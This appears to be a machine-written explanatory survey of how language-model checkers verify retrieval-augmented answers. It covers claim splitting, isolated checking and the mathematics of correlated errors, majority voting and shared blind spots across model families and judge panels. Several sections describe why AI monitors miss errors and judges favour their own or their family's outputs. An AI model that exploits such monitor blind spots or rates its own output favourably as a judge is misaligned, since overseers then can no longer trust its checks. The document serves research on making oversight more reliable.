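# Confirmation bias when language models check retrieval-augmented answers for hallucination

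## Checking an answer against retrieved passages

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents fetched for each question it answers. Companies use RAG for assistants that answer questions about their own contracts, policies and reports, and AI search engines use it on the web. The model that writes the answer, called the generator, sometimes makes statements that the documents do not support. Many operators therefore add a checker, which is any model or program that decides whether the documents support the answer. The checker is often a language model too, and sometimes the same one. Some researchers suspect that a checker that reads the answer tends to accept it, mistakes included, and they call this tendency confirmation bias.

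### How answers drift from their passages

Without retrieval, a language model answers from its weights, the billions of numbers fixed in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three weaknesses of this: the model invents plausible statements where its knowledge runs out, it knows nothing that happened after training, and it has little grasp of a company's private files. RAG adds an outside store of text. The operator cuts documents into passages and indexes them. When a question arrives, a retriever ranks the passages by shared words or by similarity of meaning, and the system pastes the best few into the generator's prompt, usually with an instruction to use nothing else. These are the source passages, the text on which the answer should rest. For a question q and a document collection D, the guide writes the probability of an answer a as

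P(a | q, D) = Σ_d P(a | q, d) × P_ret(d | q, D)

Here P_ret is the probability that the retriever picks document d, and the other factor is the probability that the model gives answer a after reading d. Systems that put several passages into one prompt skip the sum, but the same reasoning applies. Errors can come from either factor, because the retriever may favour the wrong document, or the generator may receive the right one and write something the document doesn't say. The probability of a given d also depends on the model's weights, so what the model learned in training can still affect the answer.

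*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), a study at a scientific facility, tested ten generators with the same retrieval. Their hallucination rates ranged from 5.6% to 30.6% and did not track model size or how much of the essential information the answers recovered.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one hallucinated claim, and most of those contained exactly one. The best system's answers on data protection law averaged about 18 claims each, so a checker there is typically looking for one hallucinated claim among many sound ones. These rates are rough, because the best system's rate on the civil code rose from 8.3% to 16.6% when Das and colleagues counted only claims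 that contradict the evidence. Such claims should be a subset of all hallucinated claims, so the two counts must rest on different labels.

Some of these errors are simple misreadings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, describe generators that misquote figures, confuse dates or get sums wrong even when the passage contains the right value. Other errors are subtler. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) catalogues claims that appear in the source but have lost a critical qualifier or had their direction reversed.

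A model can also answer from its training when the retrieved passages lack the answer. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) loaded the same 1,000 documents into three commercial products and asked 18 questions that the documents didn't answer. Over three rounds, CustomGPT.ai's product answered anyway in 17% of trials, OpenAI's in 22% and Google's in 98%. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small set, though chance is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 17% to 98%. Strict instructions can make a model decline even questions it could otherwise answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a generator that was told to answer only from its passages. Given three true but off-topic passages, the generator declined to answer in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, the same model got 83.7% of the questions right.

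### Faithfulness and truth

Faithfulness is agreement between an answer and its source passages, whether or not the passages are true. A hallucination here is a statement that the passages contradict or do not support. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) justify this narrow definition with the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. Plans differ and change, so the answer should come from the current policy document, regardless of what the model learned elsewhere. This definition also lets an auditor settle every dispute by reading the passages.

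A true statement can be a hallucination if the retrieved passages don't support it. When Google's product answered questions that its documents did not cover, 33 of its 53 answers were factually right, but Do Rosario and colleagues counted all 53 as violations. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) gives a more everyday example, in which a student asks what documents an application needs and the answer adds a plausible third to the two listed in the reference.

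A model can also drop a correct answer after reading a misleading passage, as *FAITH* (2026) describes. A checker that tests faithfulness would have no basis for flagging the new answer, because it compares the answer only with the passages it receives.

Scores also depend on how faithfulness is defined. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) recorded a faithfulness score of 0.978 for a model that had received no passages, because the scoring tool counted only contradictions and there was nothing to contradict. Such a measure misses unsupported statements, which are a large part of the problem.

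### A standard check, step by step

The usual procedure begins by splitting the answer into claims, each a single statement that makes sense on its own. Yu and colleagues give the example of an answer about a free trial, which splits into five claims: the policy applies to all users; no verification is necessary; the trial lasts 14 days; verified new users can get one 7-day extension; the trial includes priority email support. The splitting model receives the answer without the passages, so that the passages cannot influence the claims. It has to keep negations, quantities and qualifiers, because losing one changes what the checker tests.

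Next, a judge reads the question, the passages and one claim, and returns a verdict. A judge is a language-model checker that reads all or part of the answer before ruling. In the free-trial example, the passages restrict the offer to new users and require verification, so the judge marks the first two claims as contradicted. The passages support the third and fourth claims, but nothing in them supports the last. The support for the fourth claim is spread across three separate sentences. A judge that reads the passages in short overlapping chunks finds no chunk containing all three, and connects them only on a second pass over the full text.

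Finally the system collects the verdicts. Yu and colleagues apply a strict rule under which one bad claim flags the whole answer.

Other designs use different verdicts or instructions. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, use only two verdicts, attributable to the document or not, and count contradictions as not attributable. The judge prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) supplies a document and one sentence from a summary of it, and includes the instruction "when in doubt, label the sentence as not faithful". In all these designs, the judge sees the claim. The survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *From Generation to Judgment*, includes this in its definition of a judge as a function that takes the text under judgment and returns a score, a ranking or a choice.

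A checker can instead be isolated, meaning that it works from the source passages without seeing the answer. In an invented example, a user asks, "What was the revenue?" The retrieved passage says $4.8 million, but the generator swaps two digits and answers $8.4 million. A judge and an isolated checker would receive the following.

| | Judge | Isolated checker |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What was the revenue? | What was the revenue? |
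| Passage | Revenue was $4.8 million. | Revenue was $4.8 million. |
| Claim from the answer | Revenue was $8.4 million. | Hidden |
| Task | Does the passage support the claim? | Answer from the passage. |
| Correct output | Not supported | $4.8 million |

The isolated checker gives no verdict, so a further step has to compare its $4.8 million with the generator's $8.4 million and report the mismatch. This is easy with numbers but requires judgment when the answer is a sentence about a company's strategy. Somebody also has to write the checker's question, and a careless one, such as "Did revenue reach $8.4 million?", reveals the generator's answer. A deliberate difference between what the generator and the checker see is called information asymmetry.

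### Measuring a checker's mistakes

A checker can err by passing a wrong claim, such as the $8.4 million, or by flagging a sound one, such as a correct $4.8 million. Its false acceptance rate is the share of wrong claims that it passes, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound claims that it flags.

Plain accuracy hides the difference, because most claims are sound. Suppose that 10 claims in 100 are wrong. A checker that passes everything scores 90% accuracy and is useless. A second checker catches 6 of the 10 wrong claims and wrongly flags 9 of the 90 sound ones. Its false acceptance rate is 40%, its false alarm rate is 10%, and its plain accuracy is 87%, below that of the useless one. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of wrong items flagged and the share of sound items passed:

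balanced accuracy = 1 − (false acceptance rate + false alarm rate) / 2

The useless checker now gets 0.5, which is chance level, and the second one gets 0.75.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per claim or per answer. If one flagged claim is enough to reject an answer, a checker with a 10% false alarm rate per claim has about a 65% chance of rejecting a fully sound answer with ten claims, assuming the false alarms are independent. Measuring any of these rates also requires knowing which claims are actually wrong. Seo and colleagues reviewed 1,749 test items from 14 collections and judged 6.7% of them mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous.

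### The claim in MARCH

Researchers at Alibaba and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built MARCH, a training method centred on an isolated checker. Li and colleagues write in the paper that judges suffer from "inherent confirmation bias", through which "the verifier inadvertently reproduces the errors of the original generation". They attribute this to judges seeing the question, the documents and the answer together, which leads them to check whether the answer is coherent instead of whether the evidence supports it.

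This is plausible, but the MARCH paper offers thin support for it. It cites two works. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is about assistants that tell users what the users already believe. The study by Seo and colleagues is about label errors, example prompts and small checking models. Neither work compares a judge that sees the answer with a checker that doesn't, and the MARCH experiments don't either, so the claim that the bias is "inherent" is a hypothesis.

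Psychologists also mean something different by confirmation bias. *CogBias* (2026) traces the idea to Peter Wason's 1960 experiment, in which people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 and mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess. Later work distinguished several habits: testing only cases where one's hypothesis predicts success, reading ambiguous evidence in its favour, and remembering selectively. In all of them, a person protects a belief they already hold. A judge in a RAG system usually has no earlier belief to protect, because it receives the hypothesis and the evidence together in its prompt.

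Machine-learning researchers define confirmation bias in models by behaviour, but their definitions differ. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) notes that models "lack beliefs in the human sense" and uses the term for a model's tendency to amplify the assumptions in a user's prompt. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, apply it to model judges that are swayed by a false note about an expert's earlier verdict. In MARCH, the bias comes from the answer being checked.

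In checking, confirmation bias can be defined as a tendency to agree with an answer or hint the checker has been shown, more than the evidence warrants. An experimenter can measure it by running the same item with and without the hint. Some leaning towards the answer can be rational, because if a generator is right nineteen times in twenty, its answer is some evidence of the truth, though a checker that has the passage should hardly need that evidence.

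### Four causes of the same symptom

Suppose the checker approves the $8.4 million figure and it reaches the user. At least four different faults could have caused this, and they need different fixes, though MARCH would attribute it to confirmation bias.

The first is anchoring, in which seeing a proposed answer influences a later judgment. The judge sees "8.4" in the answer before it reaches "4.8" in the passage, and it accepts the match too readily. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies a related effect, in which the judge sees an earlier score, and treats it as distinct from a judge's other biases. Of the four faults, isolated checking removes this one most directly, because the checker never sees the 8.4.

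Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others. The same sentence about $8.4 million might therefore pass when the judge's own model wrote it and fail when another model did. The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different developer. For this reason, do Rosario and colleagues used a panel of three judges from three developers, but they described it as a mitigation that did not guarantee independence, because each judge shared a model family with one of the products under test.

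A checker can repeat the generator's error without being influenced by its answer. Suppose the passage is a badly scanned table with $4.8 million in this year's column and $8.4 million in last year's. The generator reads the wrong column, and the checker does the same without having seen the answer. The two figures agree, so the error passes. Hiding the answer from the checker doesn't prevent this, and using a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, makes the underlying point that a language-model judge has its own tendency to hallucinate.

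The last fault occurs in retrieval, before the checker runs. If the retriever fetched another company's report, and that report gives revenue of $8.4 million, the answer is faithful to the passage and the checker is correct by its own standard to approve it, but the user still gets the wrong number. If the retriever fetched nothing about revenue, a sound judge should rule the claim unsupported and an isolated checker should report that it cannot answer, but a model that draws on its training instead may do neither. Fixing a wrong document requires better retrieval, because the judge and the isolated checker would both read the same wrong page.

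## Why a checker can miss the same error: the mathematics

A badly scanned table can mislead both the generator and a checker, even if the checker never sees the generator's answer. How often such shared errors go undetected depends on how often each model errs and how much the claims they get wrong overlap.

### Two readers of one false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study the simplest case, in which two models separately judge the same fixed list of claims. Model 1 accepts a share p1 of the false claims and model 2 accepts a share p2. These shares are the models' false acceptance rates. False agreement, written FA, is the share of false claims that both models accept. The models do not disagree on these claims, so an operator who checks only disagreements will not find them.

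To derive FA, let E1 equal 1 when reader 1 accepts a false claim and 0 when it doesn't, and define E2 likewise for reader 2. The product E1·E2 is 1 only when both accept, so its average is FA. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

Cov(E1, E2) = FA − p1·p2

The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

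FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1))·√(p2(1−p2))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. FA cannot exceed min(p1, p2), because two readers cannot jointly accept more false claims than the stricter one accepts. FA must also be at least p1 + p2 − 1 when that is positive. For example, if two readers each accept 60% of false claims, they must jointly accept at least 20% of them.

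Suppose one reader accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%.

| Errors | ρ | False agreement | Share of the better reader's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Moderately correlated | 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| Overlapping as far as possible | 0.69 | 5% | 0% |

The middle correlation, 0.26, is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of different families, using classifiers that read verdicts from the models' internal activations. False agreement varies tenfold across the table while each reader's accuracy stays the same, so the operator can't tell from the models' individual accuracy scores whether the pair is safe. Low correlation isn't sufficient evidence either. If the operator replaces the 5% reader with one that accepts 10% of false claims but has a correlation of only 0.15, false agreement is 2.35%, slightly worse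 than with the 5% reader at 0.26.

### What contradictions reveal

Calculating FA this way requires labels showing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by pairing each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and asking each reader about both separately. A reader that accepts both that 61 is below 72 and that 61 is above 72 must be wrong once, whichever statement is true. If both readers accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one. The rate at which this happens is the consistency floor, and false agreement must be at least that high.

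In their worked example, two readers judge 100 such pairs. Both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. False agreement is therefore 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one reader has flipped the pair, accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one. A flipped pair looks the same as a confident correct verdict. No analysis of unlabelled verdicts can raise the floor without further assumptions. If both readers flip a pair, swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns their shared error into agreement on the truth without changing any recorded verdict.

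A low floor is therefore only weak evidence that two models share few errors. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement between text verdicts, depending on the data set. Training a model to answer opposite claims consistently would push the floor towards zero, but the model could still share many errors with another. The guarantee also requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, so it fails in RAG when the passages don't address the matter and support neither claim.

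### When one reader wrote the claim

In RAG, the generator writes the claims rather than judging them, so the terms of the formula change meaning. If the list contains only the generator's own wrong claims, the generator has in effect accepted all of them. Then p1 is 1, E1 is constant, and ρ is undefined. False agreement reduces to p2, the checker's false acceptance rate on that generator's mistakes.

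An operator can't measure this p2 with a test on ordinary false claims, because a generator's mistakes are a biased sample of such claims. A rough approximation is that the generator writes the same false claims it would accept from a list. At ρ = 0.26, both readers accept 2.2% of false claims, so the 5% reader accepts 22% of those that the 10% reader accepts. The upper limit is 50%, which is 5% divided by 10%. Gorbett and colleagues tested only fixed claims and warn that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's text.

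Two readers can make the same mistake without communicating. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which separate developers write the same program from one specification and the system combines the outputs to mask any single fault. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities worked independently, yet their versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) lists shared interpretations of ambiguous specifications among the reasons. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) summarises Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical explanation, which is that any finite specification is unclear somewhere and people with similar training tend to misread it in the same way. A retrieved passage is like the specification, and many language models have similar training,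 so two models may misread the passage in the same way.

A small model shows how large the effect can be. It is original working, as are the calculations for isolated checking and voting that follow, and none of them is a published result. Assume that every passage has one tempting wrong reading. In 5% of passages it is very tempting, and any model falls for it 80% of the time. In the other 95% a model slips into it 1% of the time. Each model then errs on about 5% of passages:

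0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0495

If the generator and checker erred independently across the whole collection, the checker would repeat about 5% of the generator's errors. In this mathematical model it repeats 65%, because four in five of the generator's errors come from the very tempting passages, where the checker is likely to err too.

### Hiding the answer

Let r be the repeat probability, the chance that a checker working alone from the passages reaches the same wrong answer as the generator. An isolated check passes a wrong claim only when this happens. If the checker reads the passage correctly or makes a different mistake, the two answers differ and the comparison flags the claim, though in the second case the system catches the error by luck.

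A judge that sees the answer has an additional way to fail. Let a be the chance that the visible answer sways it into passing an error that it would have caught alone. Its miss rate is

r + (1 − r)·a

With r = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the judge misses 44% of wrong claims, or 30% if the answer is hidden. With r = 0.65 and the same a, hiding the answer lowers the miss rate only from 72% to 65%. Hiding the answer can't lower the miss rate below r, because the checker makes the remaining mistakes even without seeing the answer. An isolated check also raises a false alarm whenever the checker misreads a passage that the generator read correctly, though in the passage model this affects under 2% of sound claims.

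The calculation assumes that the comparison step never errs and that the checker's question doesn't leak the answer. Its most doubtful assumption is that seeing the answer never helps the judge. A claim that revenue was $8.4 million might lead a judge to recheck the column headings and notice that the figure is last year's. Such a judge could miss a smaller share of errors than r.

Hiding the answer can never help an ideal checker. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, set out the relevant theorem, which David Blackwell proved. If one source of information is a garbled version of another, meaning that somebody could produce it by discarding or scrambling part of the other, then a person who uses the ungarbled source optimally will do at least as well in every decision. The passage alone is a garbled version of the passage plus the answer, because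 a checker can produce it by ignoring the answer. The case for isolated checking therefore depends on real checkers using the answer so badly that the harm from anchoring outweighs any help the answer gives, which only experiments can show.

### Five samples and a vote

An operator can run the isolated checker several times and go with the majority. If each of five samples repeats the generator's wrong answer with probability r, that answer wins a majority with probability

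10r³(1−r)² + 5r⁴(1−r) + r⁵

A stricter rule flags the claim if any sample disagrees with it, so an error passes with probability r⁵. The table shows the share of errors that pass.

| One sample (r) | Majority of five | All five must match |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% |
| 80% | 94% | 33% |

Majority voting corrects occasional errors but reinforces consistent misreadings, which follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that when independent voters are each right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as their number grows, approaching certainty. Aksu (2026) also states the reverse case in *Odds Law*, where voters who are each right less than half the time converge on the wrong answer.

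The table treats r as the same for every error, which is unrealistic. In the passage model, r is 0.8 for about 81% of the generator's errors and 0.01 for the rest. A majority vote of five checkers then raises the share of errors missed from 65%, the rate for one checker, to 76%. Requiring all five to approve lowers it to 26%, but using the average r of 0.65 in r⁵ gives only 12%. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, prove a general version of this for their model of committees. When members share a source of error, a rule of unanimous approval always lets through more bad items than it would if their errors were independent. Unanimity also rejects more sound items than a majority rule does, so the choice between them depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

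### Why more voters stop helping

Repeated samples from one model on one prompt are independent in that no sample affects the next, but they all share the same r. Aksu shows that as the number of such samples voting grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of cases in which each sample is more likely to be wrong than right. For the generator's errors in the passage model, that share is 81%, so the majority of a hundred samples would be wrong more often than a majority of five.

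In the extreme case, r is close to 1. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent when a model's original answer and fifteen further samples all give the same wrong answer. They asked trivia and science questions without supplying passages. On self-consistent errors, a detector that looked for variation between samples did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse. Checking with another model might help, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent error. That figure could be higher if both models read the same ambiguous passage.

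Different models are still far from independent. For a large committee of equally good voters, Li and Hai derive the error rate that no further voters can remove:

limiting error = Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the chance that one voter is right, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that, in this model, determine each voter's yes or no. This correlation is higher than the correlation between the verdicts. If each voter is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, close to what Li and Hai measured across model families, an infinite committee still errs about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single voter.

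The loss can also be measured in effective votes, meaning the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary as much. If the errors of n voters have an average correlation γ, they count as n / (1 + (n−1)γ) effective votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which gives about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would keep the total below 1/γ, or about 2.6.

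These results depend on simplified models. Li and Hai's formula, in particular, assumes interchangeable voters and one common cause of error. They also tested a more detailed version that gives each model its own error rates and each pair of models its own correlation. They fitted it to half the items in four tasks that 28 models had judged, then used it to predict the losses of many committees on the other half. It explained 97% of the variation in those losses, compared with 84% for a version that assumed independence.

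### What the checker cannot see

Extra checkers are also of limited use when the evidence is missing. Nothing computed from a signal Y alone can carry more information about a fact X than Y does (the data-processing inequality in information theory). A checker computes its verdict from its input, so a distinction absent from the input will be absent from the verdict.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, apply this to judges that can't see the source. In one of their cases, the question was how much people typically pay to build another storey onto their home. The generator answered that its passages didn't say, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong in three runs. The same judge flagged the reply when it also had the passages.

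That reply is correct if the passages contain no price and wrong if they contain one. The judge receives the same text in both cases, so it must pass the reply at the same rate, t, in both. Its false acceptance rate is then t and its false alarm rate is 1 − t, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 for every t, however capable the model is.

Real judges can do somewhat better because they can use knowledge that isn't in their input. A judge with some knowledge of building costs might guess that a retriever would have found a price. Kumar and colleagues treat this knowledge as a second, unreliable channel. They note that they measured no information-theoretic quantity, and that the closely matched scores of their three source-hidden judges don't establish a ceiling.

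Most RAG checkers receive the retrieved passages, but they can still lack the same information as the generator. For example, if the retriever fetched another company's report and the extract doesn't name the company, neither the generator nor any checker is told whose report it is. Aksu derives a corresponding limit for chains of checkers. If they all work from the same evidence, the chain can't do better than the best single decision that the evidence allows.

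Under Aksu's odds law, a pass from a checker multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by the share of sound claims the checker passes divided by its false acceptance rate. Suppose nine in ten claims are sound, and a checker passes 90% of the sound claims and 40% of the wrong ones. A pass then multiplies the odds by 2.25, raising them from 9 to 1 to about 20 to 1. A pass from a second checker with the same rates and independent errors would raise them to about 46 to 1. The odds would stay at about 20 to 1 if the second checker merely reproduced the first one's verdicts.

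### A common blind spot

Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, builds shared failure into a theory of people and language models that exchange and criticise statements. The theory gives each family of critics a common blind spot c, the share of wrong claims about which no critic in the family has any signal. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong, D the chance that at least one critic flags a wrong claim outside the blind spot, and f the chance that a flagged error gets fixed. After one round of criticism the share of wrong claims is

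e·[c + (1 − c)(1 − f·D)]

If each critic independently catches 60% of the errors outside the blind spot and every flagged error gets fixed, then with e = 10% and c = 0.3, one critic reduces the share of wrong claims to 5.8%, three reduce it to 3.4% and ten to 3.0%. Adding more critics from the same family cannot bring it below e·c, which is 3%. False alarms keep rising as critics are added, because a flag from any critic counts. If each critic wrongly flags 10% of sound claims, three critics together flag 27% of them and ten flag 65%. Gutiérrez argues that to get below 3%, the operator has to reduce c with new evidence, tools, human expertise or formal checks.

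No measured value of c is available yet for a RAG system, and Gutiérrez describes the parameter values in the paper's simulations as illustrative. The formula also assumes that repairs introduce no new errors. In Gutiérrez's proposed procedure, critics read one another's answers, so the resulting estimate of c could include anchoring as well as shared misreading.

Treating a blind spot as all-or-nothing may also be too pessimistic. In the passage model, each reader misreads even a very tempting passage only 80% of the time. Ten isolated readings, with one dissent enough to flag the claim, would cut misses to about 9%, but would also flag more sound claims. If every model misread such a passage every time, the same ten readings would catch none of those errors.

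## Surveys of shared mistakes across models

Researchers measure how often models make the same mistakes by giving many models the same questions and comparing their wrong answers. In most of these surveys, each model answers alone, so anchoring and self-preference can't cause the shared mistakes. For the same reason, these surveys can't show whether seeing another model's answer would sway a checker.

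### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed models' answers to multiple-choice questions, as published on two leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Stanford's HELM covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM, compared with 13% and 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random.

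Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A faulty answer key also inflates the figures, because two models that both answer correctly are then counted as sharing an error. Still, an operator cares about the overlap whatever its cause. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

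The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the repeat probability r. Suppose a checker errs on half of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and picks the same wrong option in 60% of the cases where both err. Then r is 30%, and comparing the two answers exposes the other 70% of the generator's errors.

The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 percentage points more often than two average models, while sharing a developer added about 2 points. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared base architecture 8. Accurate models' errors may overlap partly because the questions they still get wrong have a very tempting wrong option or an incorrect answer key.

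Kim and colleagues also used the best model from each developer to judge the others, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own, which is in effect isolated checking without source passages. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because wrong answers passed whenever the judge had made the same mistake. They underrated stronger models, whose correct answers didn't match the judge's errors. A checker can therefore favour its own family without recognising or preferring that family's writing. A family advantage in a judge's scores doesn't by itself establish self-preference.

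### Overlap rises with capability

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Plain agreement would be a poor way to measure this. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues correct for this with

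κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average chance, over all questions, that the two models pick the same option when each draws from its own probabilities for the options. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions have an expected agreement of 65%. If their observed agreement is 80%, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more than unrelated models would.

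Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models with which it had a higher κ. The correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

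These judges did read the answers, so anchoring may have contributed. But shared error alone could explain the whole result, because a judge with no answer key or source has to work out the answer itself and will tend to accept the mistakes it would have made. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### A checker from another family

Gorbett and colleagues tested the usual precaution, using a checker from a different developer, on 15 open-weight models from five families. The models ranged from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and judged fixed claims from five data sets. Pairing models across families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' verdicts, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and the share of false claims that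 both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The gain is small because correlation accounts for only about half of joint acceptance. The rest comes from the models' individual error rates, which switching families doesn't reliably improve. Two of the five families also contributed only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without them the rise disappears, but mixing families still helps by at most one point.

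Differences between individual pairs were far larger, with both models accepting anywhere from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. Choosing the pair with the lowest error correlation can also lead to more joint errors. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, that pair, whose models were weaker, jointly accepted 12.8% of false claims, while the best pair accepted 6.3%. An operator would do better to measure joint errors on realistic material than to choose models by developer.

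Gorbett and colleagues also replaced the models' yes-or-no outputs with classifiers trained on their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. After they adjusted both methods to call the same share of claims true, joint acceptance was 13.3% for the outputs and 9.1% for the classifiers. The classifiers' errors were no less correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the outputs), so the improvement came from higher accuracy. Part of that advantage may come from training, because only the classifiers learned from labelled examples.

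Surveys of newer models also find that errors are modestly more correlated within model families than across them. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on a mix of benchmarks and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 across them. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Among the nine judges in Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each consisted of models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

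The choice of model family seems to matter more when the checker reads a worked solution. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested 12 models from four families on one another's solutions. Models tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, and across families they accepted more wrong solutions from models whose answers resembled their own. Shared mistakes would produce this pattern, but so would a bias toward familiar reasoning. That bias can't affect surveys in which each model works alone.

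An operator may be able to find a dissimilar checker without labelled data. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them. Two replies share structure if they compress much better together than apart. After removing the effects of length and character frequencies, they found that pairs of models with less shared structure gave fewer of the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even among pairs with similar capability and replies similar in meaning. The association was modest, averaging −0.22. Committees of five models chosen by this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than equally capable committees.

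### Panels of judges

Kohli tested nine judges from seven developers and found that their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If the judges had been independent and equally accurate, that figure would have been about 0.02%.

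Some of these items are ambiguous, so a judge marked wrong may have sided with a reasonable minority of annotators. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges provided only about 2.7 effective votes. Groups of ten human labels provided between 4.0 and 5.8 across three data sets. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their average error correlation slightly, from 0.39 to 0.46.

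Because the models' errors are far from independent, majority voting often does no better than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models answering legal questions. The table lists this result alongside Kohli's three data sets.

| Task | Voters | Majority vote correct | Best single model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
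| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison favours the single model, because an operator needs labelled data to know which model is best. Voting can also help even with few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a labelling system for e-commerce, a panel of 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 effective votes but still beat every member.

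On the Colombian questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, but for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. A majority vote would discard a correct answer given by only one model, while a checker that flags any disagreement would flag the question.

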